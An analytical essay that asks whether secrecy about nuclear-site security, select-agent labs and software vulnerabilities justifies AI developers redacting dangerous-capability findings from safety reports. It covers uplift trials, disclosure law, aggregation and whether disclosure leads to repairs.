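# Why withholding facility vulnerabilities differs from withholding AI capability findings

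## What each field keeps secret, and the argument that AI is different

Organisations that run dangerous technology publish a good deal about its safety, but withhold some information because an attacker could use it. Federal rules, for example, forbid the release of the plan for the guard force at a named American nuclear reactor, which covers how many armed responders the operator can call on, what weapons they carry and how soon they arrive. AI developers, by contrast, often publish findings that a model gives useful help with a dangerous biological task. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did so in 2026 for Claude Mythos 5, and wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But developers also cut passages from these reports, partly because somebody could use the information to cause harm, which is similar to the reactor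 operator's reason.

The dispute is over whether that reason applies to AI as well as to reactors. The answer depends largely on what the older fields withhold, which is a fairly narrow set of information.

### Reactors, laboratories and software

The United States protects reactor secrets as Safeguards Information, a category Congress added to the Atomic Energy Act in 1980 as section 147. This information is not classified in the national-security sense, but unauthorized disclosure can bring civil and criminal penalties. Section 147 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, to prohibit unauthorized disclosure of information that "specifically identifies" a licensee's detailed security measures, its accounting for nuclear material, or the location of certain equipment vital to safety. The NRC can restrict such information only if it determines that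 disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by significantly raising the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage, and it must apply "the minimum restrictions needed". Courts can review its determinations, and it cannot use the section to withhold information from the authorized committees of Congress.

The Commission's own list, in the eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, includes a site's full security plan, alarm wiring, patrol routes, duress codes and lock combinations, as well as the size, armament and arrival times of response forces. Nearly all of this information is specific to one site. An exception is the adversary characteristics document, which describes the kind of attacker that plants in general must be ready to repel.

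Several kinds of information on the list can lose their protection. Shipment schedules stop being Safeguards Information ten days after the last shipment in a series. The NRC withholds the parts of inspection reports that reveal uncorrected defects, but once the operator has corrected a defect, officials may release those parts after assessing, among other things, the effect on other plants with similar systems. A document that no longer meets the criteria for Safeguards Information must lose that designation. While the protection lasts, the NRC may impose it on anyone who produces, receives or acquires the information, including people outside the plant.

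The counterpart for laboratories is the select agent law, the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*. The Secretary of Health and Human Services keeps a list of agents and toxins that could severely threaten public health, and laboratories that possess, use or transfer them must register, with some exemptions, such as for diagnostic specimens. The list is public, and the Secretary must review and republish it at least every two years. When someone files a freedom-of-information request, federal agencies may not release information showing which registered laboratory holds which agent or toxin, where the laboratory is, or what security measures it uses. They must also withhold any notice of a release, theft or loss that a laboratory has sent them. The rule for inspection reports is looser, because an agency may withhold the passages that identify a laboratory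 or its agents only if it determines that publication would endanger public health or safety.

Congress deliberately left general security policies, and statistical summaries of registrations and inspections, under the ordinary disclosure rules. A member of the public can in principle learn which pathogens the government worries about and what security it requires for them, without learning which facilities hold them.

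Software relies on a professional custom, which governments have by now partly written into law. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, people who find a flaw tell the software's maker privately and publish after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* is a standard handbook for it, from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases:

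1. Discovery: a researcher finds the flaw.
2. Reporting: the researcher tells the vendor, or a third-party coordinator if necessary.
3. Validation and prioritization: an analyst checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against others.
4. Remediation: the vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch.
5. Public awareness: the parties publish the flaw and the remedy.
6. Deployment: whoever runs the software applies the remedy.

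Publication comes before the last phase because the people who must install a patch need to know about it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, advises suppliers against "silent fixes", which customers are far less likely to install. It also advises against long delays. An embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw independently, and an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. CERT/CC generally aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, but it will negotiate and may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.

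### What AI developers test, publish and cut

An AI capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In biology, these evaluations usually measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric that covered the key steps of acquisition, and uplift was measured as the difference between the groups' scores. Because the trial graded plans, it measures help with planning and doesn't show how the same people would perform in a laboratory.

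Trials like this are slow, and developers combine them with other methods. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic also used red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and automated evaluations, which need no human participants.

A developer uses such results to make a capability finding, a statement of what the model can do, and often compares it with a threshold set in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy known kinds of weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, which concerns novel weapons, if it can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists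 whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold and judged that it had not crossed the higher one, while conceding that the second judgment was much less clear than for previous models. Capability findings can also cover subjects other than weapons, and another threshold in the policy depends, among other things, on whether automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

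A safety report is a published account of a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards, written by its developer or an outside evaluator. Developers commonly issue one, called a system card, with a new model. Anthropic has also committed to producing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report is to describe how the company's models might cause catastrophic harm, the evidence about their capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. One such report also covers jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, and what Anthropic did about them. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, wrote a safety report reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR, which also drew on non-public material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim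 of very low risk.

California law now requires some of this. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they deploy a new frontier model.

Redaction is the removal of passages from the public version of a document. Anthropic's reasons for redacting include legal obligations, intellectual property, personal privacy and public safety, which covers information that "could be exploited to cause harm". The company commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very high-level. In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) named only two reasons for redacting a passage: it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it was commercially sensitive without a matching public benefit.

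California's statute allows much the same. Under the text at AGORA, a developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Neither the statute's redaction clause nor the one in Anthropic's policy sets a date or event after which the public gets the redacted text.

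### The argument in four premises

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a reporting system for AI loosely modeled on vulnerability disclosure. Anyone who found a dangerous capability in a model would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to prepare countermeasures, giving them as much time as possible before the public learned of the capability.

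The case against such comparisons is easiest to examine in a reconstructed form. It starts from four premises about why secrecy is defensible in the older fields:

1. The secret concerns one known target.
2. Someone can repair the weakness, so secrecy buys time for the repair.
3. Outsiders are unlikely to find the weakness soon on their own.
4. A licensed holder and a regulator see what the public does not.

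Capability findings, the argument continues, fail every one of these, and so the analogies fail.

The first premise is that a secret concerns one target, so the public loses little by not knowing it and can still learn how reactors or laboratories are regulated in general. The second is the prospect of repair, which means the secrecy should end. The third makes the secrecy effective in the meantime, and under the fourth, somebody can check the operator's work while outsiders cannot.

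The phrase "specifically identifies" in section 147 is close to a legal version of the first premise. A finding that a model helps novices with virology doesn't identify a site that an attacker could go to. Often the finding applies to more than one model. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR noted, when discussing a later release, Claude Mythos 5.1, that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. On this view, a developer who cuts such a finding hides a general fact about a technology, and the public loses much more than when the NRC withholds a patrol schedule.

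An episode at the NRC illustrates the second premise. NBC News reported that thousands of sensitive documents about plant security were still available in public reading rooms around the country, including many that the agency had removed from its website after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The agency left them there. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it considered the documents of minimal use, given their age and the changes that plants had since made to their security programs and buildings. Proponents of the argument see no equivalent for a capability finding. A developer can add safeguards to its own model, but the finding that models of this kind can help with the task will remain true. On this view, redacting the finding doesn't give anyone time to complete a fix, and there is no natural point at which to lift the redaction.

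The eCFR text protects security drawings and alarm layouts only where the public cannot easily discern the features they show. An outsider would need an informant to get the duress codes. By contrast, anyone with access to a capable model can test it or try the dangerous task, and if the model is open-weight (anyone can download, run and modify it), the developer cannot monitor what they do. Other developers will also train models with the same ability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which defends the analogy, grants that capabilities found only in the most advanced models today may someday appear in models behind the frontier. The premise that outsiders cannot easily discover the secret fits software less well than reactors, since the fear that attackers will find the same flaw is one reason to keep embargoes short.

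The fourth premise applies to reactors and pathogen laboratories but hardly to software, where vendors need no licence and the main safeguard is that whoever finds a flaw tells whoever can patch it. On this argument, AI developers also need no licence, and no regulator has comparable powers over them. An analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as requiring developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but not setting any particular standards for the disclosures. Anthropic (2026) has itself proposed that frontier developers answer to a government agency with authority to act on their test results. Until such an agency exists, a redaction may leave no official with both the full text and the power to act on it.

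If all of this is right, a developer could no longer justify withholding a passage by pointing out that nuclear plants keep secrets too. It would have to explain what the passage would let a reader do that they couldn't do otherwise. This requirement applies only to passages withheld for public safety, because trade secrets, privacy and legal duties are separate grounds that don't depend on the comparison with nuclear plants.

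Even if all four premises fail for AI, developers would not necessarily have to publish everything. Together, the premises are at most enough to justify secrecy. Their absence would imply a duty to publish only if they were also necessary, which is a much stronger claim. Governments have long classified nuclear weapon designs, even though these concern no single site and no repair can make them harmless. It is also not obvious how many premises must fail before the analogy breaks down. A flaw that nobody can repair might still be worth keeping secret if nobody else is likely to find it.

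Besides capability findings, safety reports also describe weaknesses in one company's product, such as a jailbreak that still works or a gap in the security around a model's trained parameters. Even a single evaluation has parts that call for different treatment. In the bioweapons trial, Deloitte's rubric covers the key steps of acquisition, while the scores show only how much the model helped. A developer could publish the scores, withhold the rubric, and defend that choice without comparing it to reactor security.

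## Weaknesses of one target and knowledge of what can be done

The first premise of the argument is that reactors and laboratories keep secrets about one known target, whereas a capability finding concerns a technology in general. American agencies began to withhold much more unclassified information in response to the attacks of September 2001. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, the political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010) later asked when a government should share private information that terrorists could use. They drew a similar distinction, and their answer depends on the kind of information.

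### Three kinds of information

Organizational information "helps government better predict terrorist operating patterns", but it can also help terrorists see their own operational weaknesses. The Harmony Database, for example, is a Defense Department collection of more than a million documents captured in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere. Terrorists could in theory study these documents to find out what was going wrong in their organizations. The government still declassified many of them, and researchers used them to identify weaknesses that covert groups share.

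General information, such as data on electricity lines and telecommunications networks, contributes to science, good government or corporate accountability, but "can also be analyzed to identify unknown vulnerabilities".

Information about specific targets "can help society better protect potential targets, but ... reveals known vulnerabilities". Shapiro and Siegel's examples include the locations of hazardous chemicals and a series of government audits of weak defences at nuclear plants.

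In 2003 Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, used public sources to map the US fibre-optic network and identified its critical choke points. Knowing them would have helped an attacker. But Shapiro and Siegel point out that the same analysis implied cheap ways for firms to stop depending on one another's lines, which would protect the network against any kind of disaster.

Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu, of Stanford, used public information about milk pasteurization to study what would happen if somebody put botulinum toxin into the dairy supply. They briefed government and industry officials months before a journal published the paper in 2005. An official at the Department of Health and Human Services nevertheless asked the journal to hold it, calling it "a road map for terrorists", according to *Protecting Sensitive Information* (Boyd 2011), an essay that argues for more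 restraint in publishing. The editors delayed briefly and then published it. Shapiro and Siegel think the department's objection made sense only if it knew that dairies had not fixed the weaknesses, even though they were relatively easy to fix. This conclusion seems hasty, since the paper might also give a reader an idea for an attack that would not have occurred to them.

Wein's work with Manas Baveja on fingerprint checks caused less trouble. The US-VISIT program used fingerprints to stop known terrorists from entering the country through legal channels. Wein and Baveja took performance data on fingerprint readers from a government website and found that terrorists could exploit the system by reducing the image quality of their prints. They also found that scanning more fingers when someone's prints were poor improved performance, even against terrorists who knew exactly how the system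 worked. The data could have helped an attacker before anyone had this remedy, but Wein and Baveja could not have done the analysis without the data.

### A search by both sides

Shapiro and Siegel model the release of general information as a competitive search. The government and the terrorists each begin by knowing only some of a finite set of targets and methods of attack. The government decides only once, at the start, how much general information to release. In each later period, the terrorists search for something to attack and the government searches for something to fix. More information makes both searches faster.

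The terrorists must also decide when to stop searching. Another period of searching may lead to a better target, but it uses resources and gives the government time to reduce weaknesses. Shapiro and Siegel assume that these drawbacks grow over time while the benefit of searching stays constant, because terrorists do not get much better at spotting valuable targets. Eventually the terrorists stop searching and attack the best target they have found.

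Whether the government should release the information depends mainly on how efficiently each side searches. If the government finds and fixes weaknesses much faster than the terrorists find them, the terrorists may gain too little from searching, so they attack early and hit valuable targets less often. If the terrorists are much better at searching, any release is harmful. Between these extremes, release helps the government more as its ability to use the information increases relative to the terrorists'.

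A simpler version of the race leaves out the decision about when to stop. Suppose defenders search four times as fast as attackers, so attackers have a 20 percent chance of finding a given weakness first. If publication doubles the attackers' speed and triples the defenders', that chance falls to 2 in 14, or about 14 percent. If it triples the attackers' speed and doubles the defenders', the chance rises to 3 in 11, or about 27 percent. Publication therefore raises the attackers' chance only when it speeds them up by a larger factor than it does the defenders.

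Shapiro and Siegel conclude that releasing information about vulnerabilities is beneficial if three conditions hold. The government must be able to defend known targets better than unknown ones, terrorists must prefer to attack unknown targets, and analysts on the government's side must have a large enough advantage in brainpower. They believe all three usually hold, largely because the government's side includes universities, companies and anyone else who cares to look, while most terrorist groups have little capacity for research.

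They do not conclude that governments should always withhold target-specific information either. Releasing it makes terrorists more likely to learn of a site, but it can also improve the site's defences. They see no benefit in revealing which parts of government buildings are most vulnerable to vehicle bombs. But anyone can see that trains carry volatile chemicals within blocks of the US Capitol, so terrorists learn little from open discussion of it. Secrecy about a single site can also leave the people responsible for protecting it uninformed. Alaska's main telephone exchange is in Seattle, and officials there did not understand its importance until outside analysts told them. The first premise, that the public loses little when the secret concerns one target, is therefore too favourable to secrecy even in the older fields.

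### Where a capability finding fits

A capability finding is not target-specific because it does not identify a site with a known weakness. The nearest category is general information, since Shapiro and Siegel's search covers methods of attack as well as targets. One of their examples of terrorists using public information involves no target. A chemist in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, reportedly worked out how to make the nerve agent VX only after finding the formula for a precursor in a chemistry magazine.

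Capability findings still fit the category of general information only loosely. Shapiro and Siegel define general information by what analysts can discover from it, as Gorman discovered choke points from network data. Nobody can discover where a country is vulnerable from the statement that a model helps with virology, because the statement concerns the attacker's means. The model may make attackers faster whether or not its developer publishes the finding. Attackers learn from the publication that help is available. The chemist who got a formula from the magazine would learn from a capability finding only where he might ask for one.

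Boyd quotes a captured 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leader of al-Qaeda, who wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easily people could make them. The memo is direct evidence that a general warning can give an attacker an idea, even if it names no target or method. However, it is only one memo, and AI developers have already announced many findings about biology, so another announcement is less likely to alert anyone to the possibility.

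Some of the detail in an evaluation looks more like organizational information. Shapiro and Siegel's best example of this is a dataset of failed plots, which would be invaluable to researchers but also to terrorists, because each terrorist group normally sees only its own failures. A detailed account of where participants went wrong in Anthropic's bioweapons trial would also be useful to both researchers and terrorists.

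### A test of specificity

The typology and the first premise also divide information differently. Shapiro and Siegel separate general from target-specific information by asking whether the weakness is already known. The premise depends on how many targets the information concerns, and a known weakness can exist in thousands of places. Two questions get closer to what the premise needs:

1. How many systems does the statement apply to?
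2. Would changing one of them make the statement false?

A patrol schedule applies to one plant, and the operator can make it outdated by changing the patrols. Statements about what AI can do in general are at the other extreme. For example, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, states that advanced models could help adversaries find weaknesses in nuclear facilities by combining public data. The table applies the two questions to that statement and five others.

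| Statement | Systems it applies to | Would changing one make it false? |
|---|---|---|
| The guards at a named reactor take a certain time to arrive | One site | Yes |
| Airport detection swabs miss a class of explosives (a hypothetical from Shapiro and Siegel) | One product, used at many airports | Yes, if the maker changes the product |
| Terrorists can exploit US-VISIT by degrading their fingerprints | One program | Yes |
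| An attacker could spread botulinum toxin through the milk supply | Dairies across an industry | No, many would have to change |
| Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 significantly helps well-resourced attackers | One named model, though similar findings cover others | Only for that model |
| AI could find a nuclear facility's weaknesses from public data (Frontier Model Forum) | Many models and many facilities | No |

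The swab example shows that the first question has to be about designs rather than individual copies. If one airport replaced its swabs, the statement would still be true elsewhere, but the manufacturer could make it false everywhere by changing the product. Most software flaws likewise affect one product, perhaps on millions of machines, and its maker can write the patch.

The fingerprint result is specific even though Wein and Baveja started from general data. The typology classifies the data an analyst starts with, while the test classifies the resulting statement, so they can classify the same research differently.

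The sentence about Mythos 5 is harder to classify because it names a single product, and Anthropic could make it false by training the ability out of the model. But the model is the attacker's tool here, not the target, and similar findings would remain true of other Claude models. A reader of the sentence therefore learns mostly about models of that kind.

Findings can be more or less specific to one target, and a more specific finding is not necessarily more dangerous. The milk paper is in the middle of the range, and it was the one officials tried to stop.

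### How analysis makes general data specific

Boyd rejects judging each fact separately. Bruce Alberts, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, had defended the milk paper by saying that "a simple Google search" would turn up everything in it that terrorists could use. Boyd replies that thinking of the attack is an important step, and that someone can combine mundane facts into a highly sensitive product. In a 1964 government experiment, three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons designed a workable bomb using only open literature.

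Gorman's map is the clearest case of general data turning into information about specific targets. According to press descriptions that Boyd quotes, a user could click on a bank in Manhattan and see whose communication lines ran into it. One government official called it a "cookbook" for exploiting weaknesses in the country's infrastructure. When Gorman and his research partner presented it to chief information officers from financial firms, someone suggested that the pair should not be allowed to leave with their briefing.

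On this view, general information differs from target-specific information only in how much work somebody has done so far, and AI makes that work easier. The Frontier Model Forum raised a similar concern after holding workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and experts from both fields. The civilian nuclear sector has long been open with the public about safety and operations. The Forum suggests that this openness may have carried less risk when people often had to request information and piece it together by hand. Models could now piece it together and draw new inferences about a plant's layout, operations or suppliers.

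The Forum calls these capabilities theoretical and its findings preliminary, and it reports no experiment in which a model found a real plant's weakness. It also says physical barriers and mature security protect nuclear sites better than the equivalent safeguards protect biology and cybersecurity, since a thief still has to reach the material. The update is good evidence that specialists take aggregation seriously, but it does not show how much easier an attack has become.

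AI may also undermine the search model's assumptions. Shapiro and Siegel advise officials to judge a group's analytical ability by its size and by how much government pressure it faces. Those are poorer guides if a small cell can use an AI model to do the work of a research staff. Their assumption that terrorists do not get much better at spotting valuable targets also becomes doubtful. But defenders can use the same AI models, often with better data. In the simple race, if AI makes both sides ten times faster, the attackers still win one time in five. If it makes attackers five times faster and defenders only twice as fast, the attackers' chance rises to 5 in 13, or about 38 percent. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth for infrastructure, and the answer may differ by industry.

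### The Pentagon's weapons-testing reports

In 2026 the US Defense Department acted on the argument from aggregation. On July 30, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the department's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, which had long been a main public source on major weapons programs. Congress created the office in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, says that the director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal and that the documents went to a network for holders of a military access card.

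All the reports were unclassified. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes the department's justification that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine scattered data points into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of infrastructure and defence capabilities.

Critics saw another motive. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the department had already cut the office's staff by about 74 percent and its budget by nearly 80 percent. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked in a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) what analysis had led to the removal, and pointed out that the law requires an unclassified version of the report. POGO adds that another statute requires the department to post such reports on a public website.

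The history partly supports the critics. Years earlier, the Center for Public Integrity quoted a department spokeswoman as saying that the office had not posted the report online "since after 2001", although people could still get a printed copy. So the department was limiting online access long before anyone worried about modern AI. The new reason may still be sincere, because AI could have made an old concern more serious.

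The removal was a weak security measure. POGO found on August 17 that anyone who had the addresses could still open the files on the department's website, and it has since archived them. An adversary patient enough to build a profile could easily have saved copies over the previous 25 years.

Many of the reports' findings were already specific, so the reports are a less clear case of aggregation than the department's statement suggests. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reported that the office did not know whether the Army's Dark Eagle missile could withstand a cyber-attack. That statement concerns one weapon, and further tests could make it out of date. The department could have argued for cutting such passages without mentioning AI, and it needed the aggregation argument only to justify removing everything else.

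The argument has no obvious limit when used that way, since almost any true statement about a weapon could contribute to a profile. The law on reactor secrets is stricter because the NRC must tie each restriction to a significant harm. The Pentagon could have tried to meet a similar standard by having analysts use AI to build a profile from the reports, then checking whether the profile revealed anything the separate reports did not. If it did, they could have looked for the passages that caused this.

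It is also hard to trust whoever makes the decision. Shapiro and Siegel's model assumes a government that wants what is best for society, but they concede that real officials may not behave that way. Of the 186 homeland security officials they surveyed, 40 percent said they gave "a lot" of weight to possible political backlash when deciding whether to share information. A department whose weapons perform badly has its own reasons to prefer secrecy, and so does a company whose model has done something alarming in a test.

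### What remains of the first premise

Aggregation weakens the contrast between facilities and AI, mostly by broadening what regulators may need to withhold about facilities. If models can piece together a plant's weaknesses from harmless-looking records, regulators may have to withhold some general information that they now publish.

The aggregation argument applies much less to a broad capability finding. A model needs many facts about a plant to identify a weakness there, and a finding that AI helps novices with virology doesn't supply any. But the details in a safety report, such as test questions, grading rubrics and task-by-task results, might together provide a usable method even if each is harmless alone. A developer could reasonably cite aggregation when withholding them, but it would need to explain what they add up to, as the Pentagon should have done.

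Information can be dangerous even when it doesn't concern a particular target. The Frontier Model Forum says that in nuclear security, unlike in biology or chemistry, it can be hard to identify knowledge that is harmful apart from the threat to particular infrastructure. This implies that some biological and chemical knowledge is dangerous without reference to any site, so a developer can defend cutting it from a report without relying on the comparison with reactors.

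The premise is strongest as a claim about what the public can still learn. After officials intervened in Gorman's case, his university told him to publish only general summaries of his findings. That compromise was possible because a summary could leave out the dangerous details and still be useful. A capability finding is already a summary, though a developer can make it vaguer, for example by reporting that a model passed a threshold without giving the scores, and readers will still learn something important. If the developer also withholds the threshold result, there is no more general statement left to publish, whereas people who never see a reactor's patrol schedule can still read the rules that its guards must meet.

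## Whether disclosure can lead to a repair

The second premise is that secrecy about a weakness in a reactor or laboratory gives somebody time to fix it. Those who reject the comparison with AI say that a capability finding gives nobody anything to fix. Testing these claims means asking what defenders can do once they learn that a model has a dangerous ability, and whether facility owners use the time to make repairs.

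### When knowledge helps defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing text, but at first held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the decision also drew on that field. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, defended the full release of his own team's model by comparing it to information security research.

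Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought AI researchers were relying too much on this one field. They asked which side gains more when somebody publishes research that both attackers and defenders could use. The answer depends partly on what each side would have known anyway (counterfactual possession) and on whether it can apply what it reads. Three other factors determine whether publication leads to a repair:

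1. **Resources for finding a solution.** How many more people or organisations will work on the problem once they know about it?
2. **Whether an effective solution exists.** The weakness may be fundamental to the system, or a superficial change may remove it. It also matters whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether it would overwhelm any defence.
3. **The cost of spreading the solution.** The owner of a website can protect every user by changing its code, whereas a new kind of lock protects only the buildings that install it.

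If any one of these fails, disclosure may bring no benefit. Extra researchers don't help if no solution exists, and a good solution does little if it never reaches the people at risk.

Programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a discovery about locks. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only simple and fully effective remedy Blaze knew of was to give up master keys, which building managers find useful, and people would have had to replace locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he had followed the customs of computer security, where repairs are easier.

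With pathogens, a solution is less certain to exist. Research on how to make a virus can help defenders if they can develop a vaccine or treatment in reasonable time, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine.

Uranium enrichment is the worst case. If scientists had published the engineering details in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have been better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own, because centrifuge designs don't help with building shelters. Shevlane and Dafoe do note that basic knowledge of the bomb, such as the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, would have been useful for defence. Something similar applies to safety reports. Defenders can learn what to prepare for from a statement that a model helps with a kind of weapon, while the instructions the model gave would mostly help an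 attacker.

### Weaknesses in social life

Shevlane and Dafoe's main claim about AI is that its misuse often exploits ordinary social practices, which are harder to change than code. In 2019, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, which is a useful and deeply ingrained habit. Some researchers proposed warning the public about fake text, but people who become suspicious of everything they read may also stop believing what is true.

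Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that automatic detection would solve the problem. Attackers can train a model to evade a detector, and a system for detecting synthetic voices might have to monitor everybody's calls and would sometimes flag real people. They tentatively concluded that a significant share of AI publications would do more harm than good to security, though they granted that some technical, institutional or behavioural solution would exist in many cases.

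Some of these examples look less hopeless now. A company cannot stop its staff from recognising voices, but it can require more than a familiar voice to authorise a payment, such as a call back to a known number. Banks can also look for signs of fraud in the transaction itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. This is a single success that the model's developer chose to report, and a family that gets a call from a cloned voice has no fraud department to check the request. Still, it suggests that defenders can sometimes repair a procedure that relies on a social habit without having to change the habit.

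Vaccines have also improved. Less than a year after Shevlane and Dafoe's paper appeared, regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists had begun designing from the virus's published genome. Shapiro and Siegel had argued a decade earlier that genome data is obviously useful to terrorists but also speeds up vaccine development, and that a good vaccine frees money governments would otherwise spend on stockpiling medicine. Even so, Covid-19 had killed more than a million people before the first vaccine was ready.

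### Three places to make a repair

Whether a capability finding can lead to a repair depends on what people try to change: the model or its safeguards, the systems an attacker would target, or society's general defences against many kinds of attack. The claim that a finding leaves nothing to fix is most plausible for the model and weaker for the other two.

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Mythos Preview can discover and exploit serious software flaws. It kept the model off general release and gave access to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. Anthropic could restrict access because it hosts the model, so customers use it on servers Anthropic controls. A host can add safeguards, watch for misuse and cut off access, even after release. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on vulnerability disclosure, reports that the US government placed export controls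 on two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June and lifted them about two and a half weeks later, and that Anthropic then began restoring access.

Nobody can do this with an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. A later issue of *Policy Pulse* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to five months earlier. The institute called this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A repair to one company's model may therefore only gain time for repairs elsewhere.

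In the cyber case, many of those repairs are possible. Within about a month, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser. The capability finding was general, but defenders used the model to find weaknesses in specific software, and most of these had an owner who could write a patch. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure already exists for such weaknesses.

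The difficulty was the number of flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious ones to the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers. The maintainers had patched 75, or about 14 percent, and Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The figure is low partly because many reports were recent and the usual deadline is 90 days, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches that maintainers didn't announce. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so the projects were mostly short of labour. Companies working on their own code moved faster, patching over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with another Anthropic tool.

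*Policy Pulse* also cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted roughly 1,500 high or critical vulnerabilities disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patched software. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe described software flaws as easy to patch, with patches that spread quickly. That description still fits a single flaw, but it fits less well when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, because the resources for producing solutions run short.

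Anthropic recommends multi-factor authentication, stricter default settings and detailed logs because these general defences against cyber-attack help even if a particular patch arrives late. They also matter because patches cannot deal with every attack. *Cyber Disarmament* (2026) points out that even if everybody disclosed every vulnerability, attackers could still trick people into giving them access (social engineering).

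If researchers find that a model significantly helps people with basic training make a known biological weapon, the options for the model are much the same. A host can block dangerous requests or limit some functions to vetted scientists, but nobody can impose either measure on downloaded copies.

A biological attack targets the human body, which is harder to repair than software because no vendor can send it an update. The nearest equivalent to a vendor is a company that makes DNA to order, which an attacker may need as a supplier. Such companies can check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences, and they can improve those checks after a warning. These checks protect only against attackers who have to buy from such a company, whereas a Firefox patch protects every updated copy from the flaw it fixes, whoever the attacker is.

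The main repairs in biology are therefore general ones, such as monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling treatments and developing vaccines. They are useful whichever model an attacker uses, and against natural disease too. However, they take much longer than a software patch, and a vaccine developer can't learn which disease to work on from a broad statement that AI helps with biological weapons. A report that named the pathogens would be more useful to both the developer and an attacker.

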